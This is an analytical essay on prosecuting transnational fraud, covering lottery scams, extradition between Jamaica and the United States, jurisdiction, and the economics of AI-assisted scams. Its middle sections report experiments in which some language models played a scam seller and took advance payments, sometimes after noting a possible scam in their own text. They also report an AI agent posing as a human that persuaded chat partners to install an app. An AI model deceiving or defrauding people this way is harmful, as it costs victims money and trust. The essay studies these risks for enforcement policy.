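# Cross-border enforcement against fraud when AI makes fraud cheaper to start

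## How a fraud across borders works, and how a case against it proceeds

Transnational fraud is fraud in which the offender, the victim, the evidence or the money are in different countries. A caller in Jamaica can take a pensioner's savings in Florida, where the police have no power to arrest anyone in Jamaica. States deal with this by asking one another to hand over suspects, collect records or freeze accounts. They built these arrangements for a modest number of cases. AI is now reducing the money, skill and labour a person needs to start running a fraud, as distinct from what each further attempt requires. If many more people start, police and courts will have to handle many more cases or leave more of them unpursued.

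### One lottery scam from start to finish

In a lottery scam, the fraudster tells the victim they have won a prize that does not exist, then asks them to pay taxes or fees to release it. This is a kind of advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays first for something that never comes.

Fraudsters need names before they can make calls, and they can buy them from dealers. The Justice Department's *Fraudster Who Sold Personal Information of Over 7 Million Elderly Americans* describes one dealer, Troy Murray of North Carolina, who from 2016 to 2023 sold Jamaican scammers lists of elderly Americans with their telephone numbers and addresses. Buyers called, emailed or texted him, and typically paid $500 for 100 to 300 names. Murray sent out at least 22,000 lists with more than seven million names and took in over $5.2 million, an average of roughly 75 cents a name. When money-transfer firms blocked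 him, he asked for prepaid gift cards instead.

The US charges against Damion Barrett, a Jamaican whose scheme ran before Murray's trade began, show the next steps. According to *Jamaican man first to be extradited to face fraud charges* (2015), a release from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Barrett and his partners began contacting Americans in October 2008. They allegedly called from Jamaica over internet telephone lines that let them use a US area code, so the calls looked domestic. Other fraudsters falsify the caller ID, which is called spoofing. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) also counts faked email and web addresses as spoofing.

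The callers told people they had won cash and prizes. To support the story, the group sent messages supposedly from a real sweepstakes company, the Internal Revenue Service and the Federal Reserve. Barrett later agreed that prosecutors could have proved this, according to ICE's *First Jamaican ever extradited to US in connection with international lottery scheme* (2015).

The fraudsters then asked for a fee, which is usually presented as a tax, an insurance charge or a customs duty. Victims rarely pay only once. In another Justice Department case, a man named Stewart admitted that he kept contacting victims for as long as he could persuade them to send more.

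Barrett's victims allegedly sent thousands of dollars to middlemen in South Florida, who forwarded the money to Jamaica. Such a middleman is called a money mule, a person who receives stolen money through an account or at an address and passes it on. Benjamin Mizer, then head of the Justice Department's Civil Division, said that the organisers also use people in the United States "to make their scheme appear less suspicious". An elderly person who would hesitate to send money to Montego Bay may be willing to send it to Miami. But the mule is also the member of the group whom American police can most easily reach.

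A scheme like this needs a few people with telephones, but much larger operations work from scam centres, where many people, some of them trafficked, run frauds for an organised group. INTERPOL reports that traffickers have brought people from nearly 80 countries into these centres.

### The steps of a case

A criminal case against a scheme like Barrett's has nine steps: complaint, linking of complaints, identification, evidence from abroad, charge, arrest, extradition or local trial, sentence, and recovery of money. These steps overlap, and no single country controls all of them.

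The victim's country controls the **complaint**. An American can report a fraud to the local police, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Some of these reports end up in a shared database, the Consumer Sentinel Network, which both American and foreign police can use. According to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources besides the FTC, including the FBI and Western Union, and holds 30 million fraud reports from 2020 to 2025.

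**Linking** complaints matters because a single complaint is usually too small to justify pursuing a case abroad. The median loss was $500 in Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), a survey of more than 5,100 US adults, and no prosecutor will seek an extradition over that amount. So the FBI groups related complaints into referrals for local, state, federal and foreign police. The victim's country still does this work, but it can prompt another country to act. In December 2025 India's Central Bureau of Investigation raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), American complaints linked to the network totalled $48.7 million in losses, which encouraged the Indian agency to pursue it.

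**Identification** means getting from a telephone number and a false name to a person. Much of the evidence is electronic and consists of subscriber details, traffic records and content held by telephone, internet, payment or AI companies. Investigators can also start with the people involved in their own country. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes an FBI agent who worked for years on a lottery ring before he linked a US resident to it, which led to 27 arrests.

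When an investigation crosses a border, the investigator depends on another country's government. The requesting state is the country that asks for a suspect, for evidence or for a freeze on money, and the requested state is the country it asks. Mutual legal assistance (MLA) is the formal process by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case, and the central authority is the government office that sends and receives the requests. The requested state controls this step, and either country can be in that role. If the internet telephone company is American, US police can get its records at home, while a Jamaican prosecutor who wants to try the same caller must ask the US government for them.

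Two treaties set common rules for such requests. The Budapest Convention is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which is open to states outside Europe. The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

Mutual legal assistance is for criminal cases. An agency that brings civil suits, such as the FTC, often has to hire foreign lawyers and send a letter of request to a foreign court, which may decline to help. Some countries don't allow investigators to gather evidence before a suit begins, when they need it most. The FTC calls international actions difficult and expensive. It has brought roughly 150 cross-border actions in two decades, an average of seven or eight a year.

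The state that intends to try the suspect brings the **charge**, and it needs jurisdiction to do so. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make its law apply to conduct, to try that conduct in court, and to enforce the law on its own territory. When a fraud is committed from abroad, a state may have the first two powers but be unable to use the third where the suspect is. A grand jury in Florida could charge Barrett over calls he made in Jamaica, but American officers could not go to Jamaica and arrest him.

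**Arrest** therefore falls to the country where the suspect is. The same indictment named Oneike Barnett, also a Jamaican citizen. Barnett was in Orlando, according to the Justice Department's *Jamaican Citizen Pleads Guilty in Connection with International Lottery Scheme*, so the United States could arrest and try him without asking another country. For Barrett, it had to send a request to Jamaica, whose police made the arrest. In a larger case described by the FTC, Jamaica likewise arrested eight suspects and sent them to North Dakota to face American charges over a scheme that took more than $5.7 million from at least 90 people.

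**Extradition** is the formal surrender of a suspect by one state to another for trial or punishment. The requested state decides whether to grant it and commonly applies dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries before one helps the other. The alternative is a **local trial**. In a statement that ICE published after Barrett's surrender, Jamaica's police commissioner, Carl Williams, warned other scammers that a Jamaican court would convict them or Jamaica would send them to the United States. In a local trial, Jamaica controls the charge, the proceedings and the sentence, but the victims and many of the records are in the United States. Jamaica also bears the cost, which is heavier for a small state, a country (often an island) whose population and budget support only a few specialist investigators, prosecutors and judges.

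The court that tries the case sets the sentence. Barrett faced a maximum of 30 years and received 46 months, according to the Justice Department's *First Jamaican Man Extradited to United States*.

**Recovery of money** has to start first, although it comes last in the court file. A judge can order an offender to repay victims, as the judge in Barnett's case did, but victims can collect only what the offender still has, and money in a foreign bank is under the control of the country where the bank is. A payment-stop request, an urgent request to banks or foreign police to freeze a transfer, offers a better chance. It has to go out while the mule still holds the money, often before anyone knows the caller's name. Two-thirds of the victims in the Gallup survey recovered nothing.

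### How much fraud there is

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and the FBI puts the losses at $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The FBI classes 452,868 of the complaints, fewer than half, as cyber-enabled fraud, in which criminals use the internet or other technology to deceive or steal. These complaints account for $17.7 billion, or about 85 per cent of the losses. Investment fraud alone accounted for $8.6 billion. Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud is a much smaller category, with 5,623 complaints and $194.1 million in losses, but its losses nearly doubled in a year and averaged about $34,500 a complaint.

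These totals include fraud by offenders inside the United States, so they do not measure cross-border fraud alone. They are also inexact counts of crimes, because some people file twice and the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If one of Barrett's victims complained about forged messages from the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI might well record the case as government impersonation and leave it out of the lottery figure.

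The larger gap is the fraud that victims never report to the authorities. Gallup found that 79 per cent of victims told somebody, mostly a bank or a payment platform, but that only 13 per cent of scams reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among victims who made no formal report, 75 per cent did not believe that reporting would get their money back and 58 per cent were unsure where to go. An older study by K. B. Anderson, which the FTC cites, found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC's total of reported losses for 2025 is $15.9 billion. Adding it to the FBI's total would count some losses twice, since the FBI feeds its complaints into the FTC's database.

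Estimates that try to correct for unreported losses vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 and arrives at $148.2 billion for 2025. The FTC has put the true cost for 2024 as high as $195.9 billion. People aged 60 and over reported $3 billion in losses in 2025, and the agency estimates that they actually lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). The FTC explains that underreporting is poorly understood, especially for large losses. This matters because a few very large losses dominate the totals. Multiplying by seven overstates these losses if people who lose $200,000 nearly always complain, but the high estimates may be about right if shame keeps them quiet.

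The usual estimate of worldwide losses to scams is $442 billion. INTERPOL gives this as the loss "in 2025 alone" and credits the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit that campaigns against scams. The estimate comes from an online survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets. The Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2025) explains the method with the American numbers. Of 2,500 American adults, 558 said they had lost money to scams in the past twelve months. Applying that share to 267 million adults gives 59.6 million victims, and multiplying by an average loss of $1,086.70 gives $64.8 billion.

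INTERPOL's description of the result is wrong in two ways. The American interviews took place in February and March 2025, so most of the year they asked about fell in 2024. The sum also covers only the 42 markets, none of them in the Caribbean, so it leaves out much of the world. The alliance's previous estimate of $1.03 trillion, which GSMA's *Towards an inclusive digital nation* (2025) quotes, was extrapolated to the global population. The new survey also discarded at least the top 2 per cent of reported amounts, and 5 per cent in some countries. The drop between the two estimates is therefore not evidence that fraud fell. Discarding the largest answers guards against mistakes and inventions, but it also excludes some real victims who lost everything.

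The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate of $64.8 billion for the United States is close to Gallup's $68 billion mostly by luck. Gallup found that about 6 per cent of American adults, or 15 million people, were victims in 2025, and its total implies an average loss of some $4,500. The alliance found nearly four times as many victims in a year, almost 60 million adults, who lost about a quarter as much on average. The number of victims matters to police and prosecutors at least as much as the dollars, since each victim is a possible complaint.

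## How AI changes the cost of starting and running a fraud

A fraud pays if the money from the people who fall for it covers the cost of talking to everyone else, the cost of setting up and the risk of punishment. As a formula, the condition is

N(dG − c) − F − qS > 0

Here N is the number of people the fraudster contacts, and d is the share of them who pay. G is what the fraudster keeps from each payer after the middlemen take their cut, and c is the cost of one conversation. F is the cost of everything a person needs before the first call. The last term multiplies q, the chance of punishment, by S, the offender's loss if punished. The formula is crude because it assumes that every victim pays the same amount, that every conversation costs the same, and that offenders judge a small risk of prison by its expected loss. But it separates costs that people tend to lump together when they say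 that AI makes fraud cheaper.

AI affects c most directly, because a language model can write messages that a fraudster would otherwise pay someone to write. It lowers F where starting a fraud used to require something like fluent English or a plausible face on a video call. INTERPOL reports that sellers on hidden marketplaces offer ready-made video avatars and cloned voices at affordable prices, and that ten seconds of recorded speech is enough to clone a voice. AI can also raise N, since one operator can keep more chats going, and it may raise d if the messages are more persuasive. It doesn't change S, and it changes q only indirectly, if the number of offenders grows but the number of police doesn't. Most of what determines G is unchanged, because someone still has to receive the money and pass it on.

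When the cost of reaching each person (c) falls, an existing group talks to more people, so police and courts face a case with more victims but the same defendants. A fall in the fixed cost of starting a fraud (F) lets people who could not have run one before start one, and each person who does is a new suspect to identify, charge and perhaps extradite.

### What a conversation costs

The best recent measurement of c comes from Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), an experiment at the security company F-Secure. It tested whether ten publicly available language models would play the seller in a small advance-fee fraud, in which someone advertises a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded, and the same model played the buyer. Of the 1,200 conversations, 737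 (61 per cent) ended with the buyer paying in advance, typically by the third turn. Running both sides cost at most $18.12 in total, or 1.5 cents a conversation, and a real fraudster would pay for only one side.

If we ignore F and qS for now, a conversation covers its own cost when dG is larger than c, so d must exceed c divided by G. The sellers in the experiment asked for $70, or for half of it in advance if the buyer hesitated. If G is the lower amount, $35, and an AI conversation costs 1.5 cents, d must exceed about 0.04 per cent, or one person in 2,300. If a person holds the conversation and we assume that the labour costs $1, d must exceed about 2.9 per cent, or one in 35. If one person in a hundred pays, a hundred conversations bring in $35 and cost $100 with human labour or $1.50 with AI.

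The 61 per cent figure does not show how often people would pay, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and accept a delivery fee. Their instructions also mentioned a simulation, which Squire thinks may have made them more cooperative. Because one model played both parts, the result does not separate the seller's skill from the buyer's gullibility. These limits hardly matter for the cost argument, since the conversations would still cover their cost if people paid a thousandth as often as the simulated buyers did.

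| Who holds the conversation | Cost per person contacted | Share who must pay $35 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, cheapest model tested | 0.1 cents or less | 0.003% |
| AI, average of the ten models | 1.5 cents | 0.04% |
| AI, most expensive model tested | 4.1 cents | 0.12% |
| A person (assumed cost) | $1 | 2.9% |
| AI, with a bought name at 75 cents | 76.5 cents | 2.2% |
| A person, with a bought name at 75 cents | $1.75 | 5.0% |

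The last two rows account for lottery scams. On a marketplace site the buyers come to the seller, but a lottery scammer has to find people to call, and Troy Murray sold names to scammers for about 75 cents each on average. Replacing the caller with a model cuts the break-even share by a little more than half if the cost of the name is included, compared with a factor of 67 if it is left out.

A lottery scam also takes far more than $35 from each person who pays. A caller who gets $5,000 from each of them can spend $50 of labour on every person contacted and still break even if one in a hundred pays, so the cost of talking to people never made such a fraud unprofitable. The frauds that become profitable when conversation gets cheaper are mostly those that take small sums from each victim, and no prosecutor will pursue such losses abroad one at a time.

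The cost of entry then determines how many people the fraudster has to reach to break even. Suppose that one person in a thousand pays $35 and each conversation costs 1.5 cents. The fraudster earns an average of two cents per contact, so recovering $500 in setup costs takes 25,000 contacts. If human labour raised the cost of each conversation to $1, the fraudster would lose an average of 96.5 cents per contact and could not break even at any volume. A listing for one set of patio furniture will never attract 25,000 people. The fraudster would need many listings, accounts that the site does not delete and a way to collect the money, and Squire points out that the experiment covered none of these.

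The models behaved very differently. xAI's Grok refused all 120 of its conversations. Meta's Muse broke off in 55 to warn the buyer, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role but let the buyer pay on delivery. These responses protect people only from fraudsters who choose one of those models, and the four cheapest models in the test complied almost every time. In 133 conversations, the model playing the seller identified a possible scam in its own text but took the money anyway.

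Only the guarded buyer often refused to pay. It asked for evidence that the seller was a person it could find again, and it paid in 21 per cent of the conversations that went ahead, often after the seller had made up a name or telephone number. An investigator could not trace the seller from a made-up name.

### Labour in the scam centres

The frauds that cause the largest losses involve much longer contact than a three-turn exchange about furniture. In romance baiting, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance online over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from such operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money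 launderers and AI specialists.

Most of the work they described is typing. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent made first contact with targets and built up trust, working from playbooks and under quotas that managers enforced with threats of violence. One Malaysian worker said of the scripts, "we just had to copy and paste". The other 13 per cent ran the technology and the money laundering, managed the rest of the staff and handled the last stage, in which a senior specialist takes over contact with the victim and extracts the money. The 87 per cent figure comes from this one division, although the paper's abstract applies it to scam labour in general.

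Some entry costs were already low before AI played much of a role. A trafficked worker in Cambodia had heard that a copy of an investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. People were the expensive part, because the syndicates had to recruit, house, train and guard them.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, and write replies based on the chat so far. Managers, fearing that the Chinese government was watching, told them to avoid Chinese models. A minority described trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. But none of the insiders described a romance-baiting scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said this was because trafficked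 labour was still cheaper than paying for a model by the message.

Three things help explain why this differs from Squire's 1.5 cents. A syndicate does not pay market wages to people it holds captive. A romance-baiting chat runs for weeks, and a model has to process the earlier messages, or a summary of them, each time it replies. The interviews are also at least a year older than the experiment, and Gressel and colleagues already saw prices falling.

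The syndicates save labour by choosing their victims. Workers find out early about a target's job, daily routine and investment experience, and they drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep doubting. If conversation becomes cheap enough, syndicates will have much less reason to be selective and can keep talking to people they now drop. These additional victims would typically lose less, since many have less money, but there would be more victims overall.

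The interviews relate to c. To test whether AI might also raise d, the same researchers had 22 people chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on two models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 per cent of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four). Participants also gave the agent higher trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages.

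This result has several limitations. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, so they were less practised than people who do this all day under threat. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may explain some of the gap. Participants had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most real targets stop answering early on. And installing an app is a much smaller step than sending one's savings. The trial does show that models from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week at least as well as briefly trained people could, but it does not measure d in a real fraud.

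### Evidence from closed accounts and public reports

AI companies can observe part of this directly because they can examine what suspicious account holders ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and for impersonating the police. The lead came from WhatsApp. *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that the group used the model to create personas, translate conversations, produce promotional material and help with internal work, and that OpenAI found signs of forced labour. The insiders listed much the same uses.

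A case from earlier in the year comes closer to automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, also run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators used both an automated chatbot and prompts they typed themselves, a combination OpenAI considered unusual.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including scams and fraud. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the misuse involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared only in a case of distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. So the fraudsters Anthropic caught worked without its strongest models.

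This evidence mainly shows existing groups lowering c and raising N. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reports that the users OpenAI had banned, including an organised scam network, were adding AI to the way they already worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they also still depended on ordinary websites and social media accounts.

There is much less evidence that a lower F has drawn new people into fraud. INTERPOL says that AI has lowered the barriers to entry, but it bases this on the tools for sale, not on a count of first-time offenders. Company reports are a poor source of evidence on beginners, because a lone newcomer with a few dozen chats is less conspicuous than a compound in Cambodia, and someone who runs a downloadable model on rented computers has no account for the developer to close.

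The companies may also miss a good deal of romance baiting, because so much of it is friendly small talk. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 generated romance-baiting dialogues through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The tools flagged some of them, but every flag was a mistake, such as labelling a joke as harassment. In the same test, Meta's tool caught 97.6 per cent of the tax scams, which contain explicit threats.

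Reports from the public are consistent with conversation becoming cheaper for fraudsters. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that need a reply grew by about 100 per cent a year, and scams that rely on a link grew by 57 per cent. The spread of scam centres full of trafficked workers over the same years would also produce this pattern. The growth began more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and some of it may only mean that more people post their messages.

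Potential victims can also use AI, which may lower d. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than fraudsters use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This ratio is only partly reassuring, because a fraudster can use ChatGPT once to write a script for thousands of people, while each check protects one person who was already suspicious.

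### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable

INTERPOL reported in its 2026 assessment that AI-enabled frauds "are estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable" than other frauds. Its press release omits the word "estimated". The figure comes from a January 2026 analysis by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments for governments and banks. Burns Koven presented the comparison to a US Senate committee the same month (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026).

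Chainalysis compared cryptocurrency scams whose payments to sellers of AI tools were visible on a blockchain, the public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers, with scams that had no such payments. The sellers were often Chinese vendors on Telegram who offered face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Scams with visible payments took in $3.2 million each on average and those without took in $719,000, which gives the ratio of 4.5. Chainalysis did not subtract the scams' spending, so the ratio compares revenue, and INTERPOL was wrong to describe it as a comparison of profit.

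The larger difficulty is that big operations buy more of everything, and Burns Koven does not describe any adjustment for size. Two other ratios in the same testimony suggest that size explains much of the difference. Scams that bought phishing kits were "688 times more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A phishing kit is a package of fake websites and the software to run them. A good one surely helps, but it is implausible that it multiplies a given group's income by 688. Buying one is mostly a sign that a group is professional, and the same is very likely true of buying face-swapping software.

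The comparison could also err in the other direction and understate AI's effect. Burns Koven says that many scams pay for AI through ordinary channels, which Chainalysis cannot see, so the group "without" AI includes many users. To measure the effect reliably, researchers would have to follow the same operations before and after they bought the tools, or compare operations that were equally large beforehand.

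According to the testimony, the AI-linked scams received an average of 35.1 transfers a day and the others 3.89. Their median daily revenues were $4,838 and $518. Dividing revenue by transfers gives roughly $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This is only a rough check because it mixes medians with averages, but it suggests that the AI-linked scams collected many more payments of about the same size. Burns Koven reads the figures as a sign that AI also makes the larger scams more persuasive, but the figures offer little support for that.

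INTERPOL also claims that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, can plan and execute "entire fraud schemes". The steps it lists are researching victims, harvesting credentials, breaking into systems, choosing valuable data, calculating a ransom and writing the ransom note. These steps describe data theft and extortion rather than fraud, because the victims pay out of fear and not because they believe a false story. INTERPOL's example comes from a threat report by Anthropic (2025), in which an attacker used the coding tool Claude Code against 17 organisations and demanded up to $500,000, according to Tech Economy. The cases in the report's separate chapter on fraud, such as a chatbot for romance scams and a service for synthetic identities, would have been less dramatic but better examples.

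### What victims report

Few American fraud complaints mention AI, although insiders say it has spread widely through the scam industry. In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, about 2 per cent of all complaints. Their losses came to $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses, and investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that. Only 54 complaints about lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud mentioned AI, about 1 per cent of that category, with losses of $4.5 million. The FBI's tables on older victims cannot show a trend because the FBI did not record the AI label in earlier years.

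The FBI believes that many victims do not realise AI played a part. As evidence, it cites the gap between total losses to investment fraud and the much smaller losses in investment complaints that mention AI. But the gap would be the same if most investment fraud involved no AI.

The seven-day trial gives a better reason to think that victims don't notice AI. Some participants suspected that their partner was a machine, though nearly all of them persuaded themselves otherwise. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified which one, but fraud victims rarely get that hint. Victims also can't see much of the AI use in scam centres, because a well-translated message looks like one from someone who writes well.

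The label can also include frauds committed without AI. A victim may blame AI for something a person did, and a complaint about a fake AI trading program may well count as AI-related. The 2 per cent figure measures how often people who complain mention AI.

The FBI's tables also allow a rough comparison with the 4.5 figure, using losses per victim. Investment complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $145,000, against $118,500 for investment complaints overall. In romance and technical support fraud, complaints that mention AI report lower average losses than complaints overall. For romance fraud, the figures are about $30,000 and $40,000. These averages depend on which victims noticed the AI, and loss per victim is not the same as revenue per operation. Still, they fit the pattern in the Chainalysis data that when AI is associated with more money, the increase seems to come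 mostly from a larger number of payments. That is worse for enforcement than an increase in payment size, because each extra payment can mean another victim and another complaint.

### Whether moving the money is the real limit

An objection to the whole argument is that fraud has always been limited by ways to receive money, not by people to talk to victims. A lottery scammer can more easily find a cousin to make calls than someone in Miami to receive the money. Banks close accounts, transfer firms block customers, as they blocked Murray, and each money mule can handle only so many payments before somebody notices. Suppose a fraudster's mules can take in 50 payments a month. Once the callers find 50 payers a month, a fall in c saves some wages but brings in no more money, however many people a model talks to. On this view, large numbers of new fraudsters will not appear, because they will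 have no way to receive the money.

The objection has force for a beginner who has to build everything alone, but beginners can rent the part they lack. Burns Koven describes Chinese-language laundering networks that advertise on online marketplaces, where an intermediary holds the payment until both sides have done their part and customers leave ratings. INTERPOL reports similar markets that sell laundering alongside phishing tools and chatbots for grooming victims. A newcomer who uses such a service pays for laundering out of the proceeds, so its cost is deducted from G instead of being part of F.

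Cryptocurrency removes the need for some mules, and it was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total. Fraudsters can also use AI deepfakes to pass the identity checks for exchange accounts. This costs about $20 and takes 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, and such deepfakes defeat standard checks for a live face 58 per cent of the time.

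This reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. Launderers also have limits, and if AI brings them many more customers, they can charge more, which lowers G until the smallest frauds are no longer profitable. Fraudsters who can place only a fixed number of payments also have a reason to talk to far more people, since conversation is cheap, and pursue only those with the most to lose. The number of victims would then stay about the same, but the average loss would rise.

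## Which country may prosecute, and how it obtains the suspect

Prosecutors can charge a fraudster who works from abroad only if their own country's law covers what the fraudster did. Most cross-border frauds easily meet this condition, often in several countries. Getting the suspect into court is much harder, because a country's power to enforce its law, unlike the other two powers that make up jurisdiction, stops at its border unless the other country agrees to help.

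The power to try a suspect is separate from the power to arrest him abroad, as an extreme case shows. US drug agents had no authority to arrest a doctor, Humberto Álvarez Machaín, in Mexico, but they had him abducted from his practice in Guadalajara and flown to Texas to face charges over the murder of an American agent. The US Supreme Court held that the abduction did not bar a trial because the extradition treaty with Mexico did not forbid such abductions, as the Jamaican attorney Hugh Wilson recounts in *Extradition and ministerial discretion* (2010).

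### Why both countries can try the caller

Suppose a caller in Montego Bay persuades a woman in Ohio to send $5,000 to release a prize. Jamaica can prosecute because the caller told the lie there, and territory is the most widely accepted basis of jurisdiction. The United States can also claim that part of the crime took place on its territory, because the woman heard the lie and paid in Ohio.

Some states claim jurisdiction over conduct wholly outside their borders if it causes serious harm inside them (the effects principle). This principle adds little in this example because the call itself reached Ohio. A state may also prosecute its own citizens for what they do abroad, if its statutes allow it. Jamaica would need to rely on nationality in this way if the caller had moved to Panama. Some states also claim jurisdiction because the victim is their citizen, though this is more controversial.

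American prosecutors usually charge wire fraud, or mail fraud if letters or money went by post or courier. O'Sullivan (2024) gives their motto as "when in doubt, charge wire fraud". Both crimes require a scheme to defraud, an intent to defraud and the use of the wires or the mail to carry out the scheme. Each transmission can be a separate count, so Damion Barrett was indicted on 37 counts of wire fraud, plus one of conspiracy.

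US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. O'Sullivan finds nothing in the wire fraud statute that overcomes this presumption. A prosecutor must therefore show that a fraud run from abroad is still a domestic crime, and the federal appeals courts disagree about how much activity in the United States this requires.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, requires little connection to the United States to prosecute a fraud run from abroad. Lee Elbaz ran a large one and was sentenced to 22 years for conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud, each based on a transmission to a victim in Maryland. According to Justia's summary, *US v. Lee Elbaz* (2022), the court agreed that the wire fraud statute does not apply abroad, but held that the crime is the misuse of American wires, so Elbaz had committed it in the United States.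 On the conspiracy count, the court explained that a conspiracy takes place wherever someone acts to further it, even where "the defendant has never set foot", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overseas Crime in the United States*. The court ruled for Elbaz only on restitution, finding the order too broad.

The Second Circuit in New York requires the American wires to be a core part of the scheme. It found that they met this test in the corruption case over FIFA, football's governing body. Two defendants had each received roughly $2.5 million of their $3.3 million in bribes through US accounts or in dollars wired from the United States, according to Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Upholds FIFA Convictions, Denying Extraterritoriality and Vagueness Challenges*.

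Sources disagree about which courts are on each side. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Extraterritorial Application of the Wire Fraud Statute* (2025) tentatively places the Ninth Circuit with the Second. Elbaz's petition to the Supreme Court placed it with the Fourth and said that the Third Circuit applies the statute abroad, according to Reed Smith's *The De-Internationalization of Wire Fraud*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The disagreement matters for frauds with only an incidental connection to the United States. A lottery scammer should lose under either test, because calls to Americans are the core of the scheme.

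### When two countries have a claim

No general rule of international law ranks the countries that could prosecute. Under Jamaica's *Extradition Act*, when two foreign states request the same person, the minister of justice weighs how serious the offences are, when each request arrived, and the person's nationality and usual residence. The Act does not rank Jamaica's own claim to prosecute against a foreign one.

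If Jamaica has already charged or imprisoned the suspect, the minister can postpone the extradition until the Jamaican case or sentence is over, or temporarily send the suspect to the requesting state for trial. A finished Jamaican trial can rule out extradition altogether, so even a light sentence in Jamaica may end an American case. This is because Jamaica will not surrender people for an offence if its rules on previous acquittal or conviction would protect them from a second trial at home.

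In practice, the country that holds the suspect has the strongest position, and suspects who travel may lose the advantages they have at home. Police in Panama detained a Jamaican, Adrian Lawrence, in January 2023, and he had appeared in federal court in New York by 10 February, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Jamaican 'Mastermind' extradited from Panama to US on lottery scam charges* (2023).

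### From request to surrender

The United States and Jamaica signed their extradition treaty in Kingston on 14 June 1983. When Reagan (1984) sent it to the Senate, he called it the first modern American extradition treaty in the Caribbean and stressed that it expressly covers conspiracies and attempts. He was thinking of drug trafficking, but covering conspiracies and attempts also suits a lottery scam, in which one person makes the calls and another collects the money. Jamaica's Extradition Act, which came into force in July 1991, sets out the procedure.

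The request goes to Jamaica's minister of justice with an American arrest warrant, a description of the suspect, the facts and the law, and enough evidence to justify an arrest. If the minister sees no legal bar and is willing to extradite, the minister issues an order called an authority to proceed. The minister can ask for more information before deciding.

A government can stop a request at this point for political reasons. In 2010 Jamaica's government declined to proceed against Christopher Coke, whom the United States wanted on drug and gun charges. Prime Minister Bruce Golding said that some of the evidence came from phone intercepts that broke Jamaican law and that the rest was too weak. Wilson argued that a court should decide whether such evidence is admissible. Jamaica surrendered Coke later that year.

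If a suspect might flee, a magistrate can issue a provisional warrant before the minister has acted. Under the treaty, the United States then has 60 days from the arrest to deliver its formal request and supporting documents. If it misses that deadline, Jamaica must release the suspect. The deadline gives suspects limited protection because police can arrest them again when the documents arrive. In *Regina vs Director of Public Prosecutions* (2001), Jamaica's Supreme Court rejected a suspect's objection about late documents partly because rearrest was possible.

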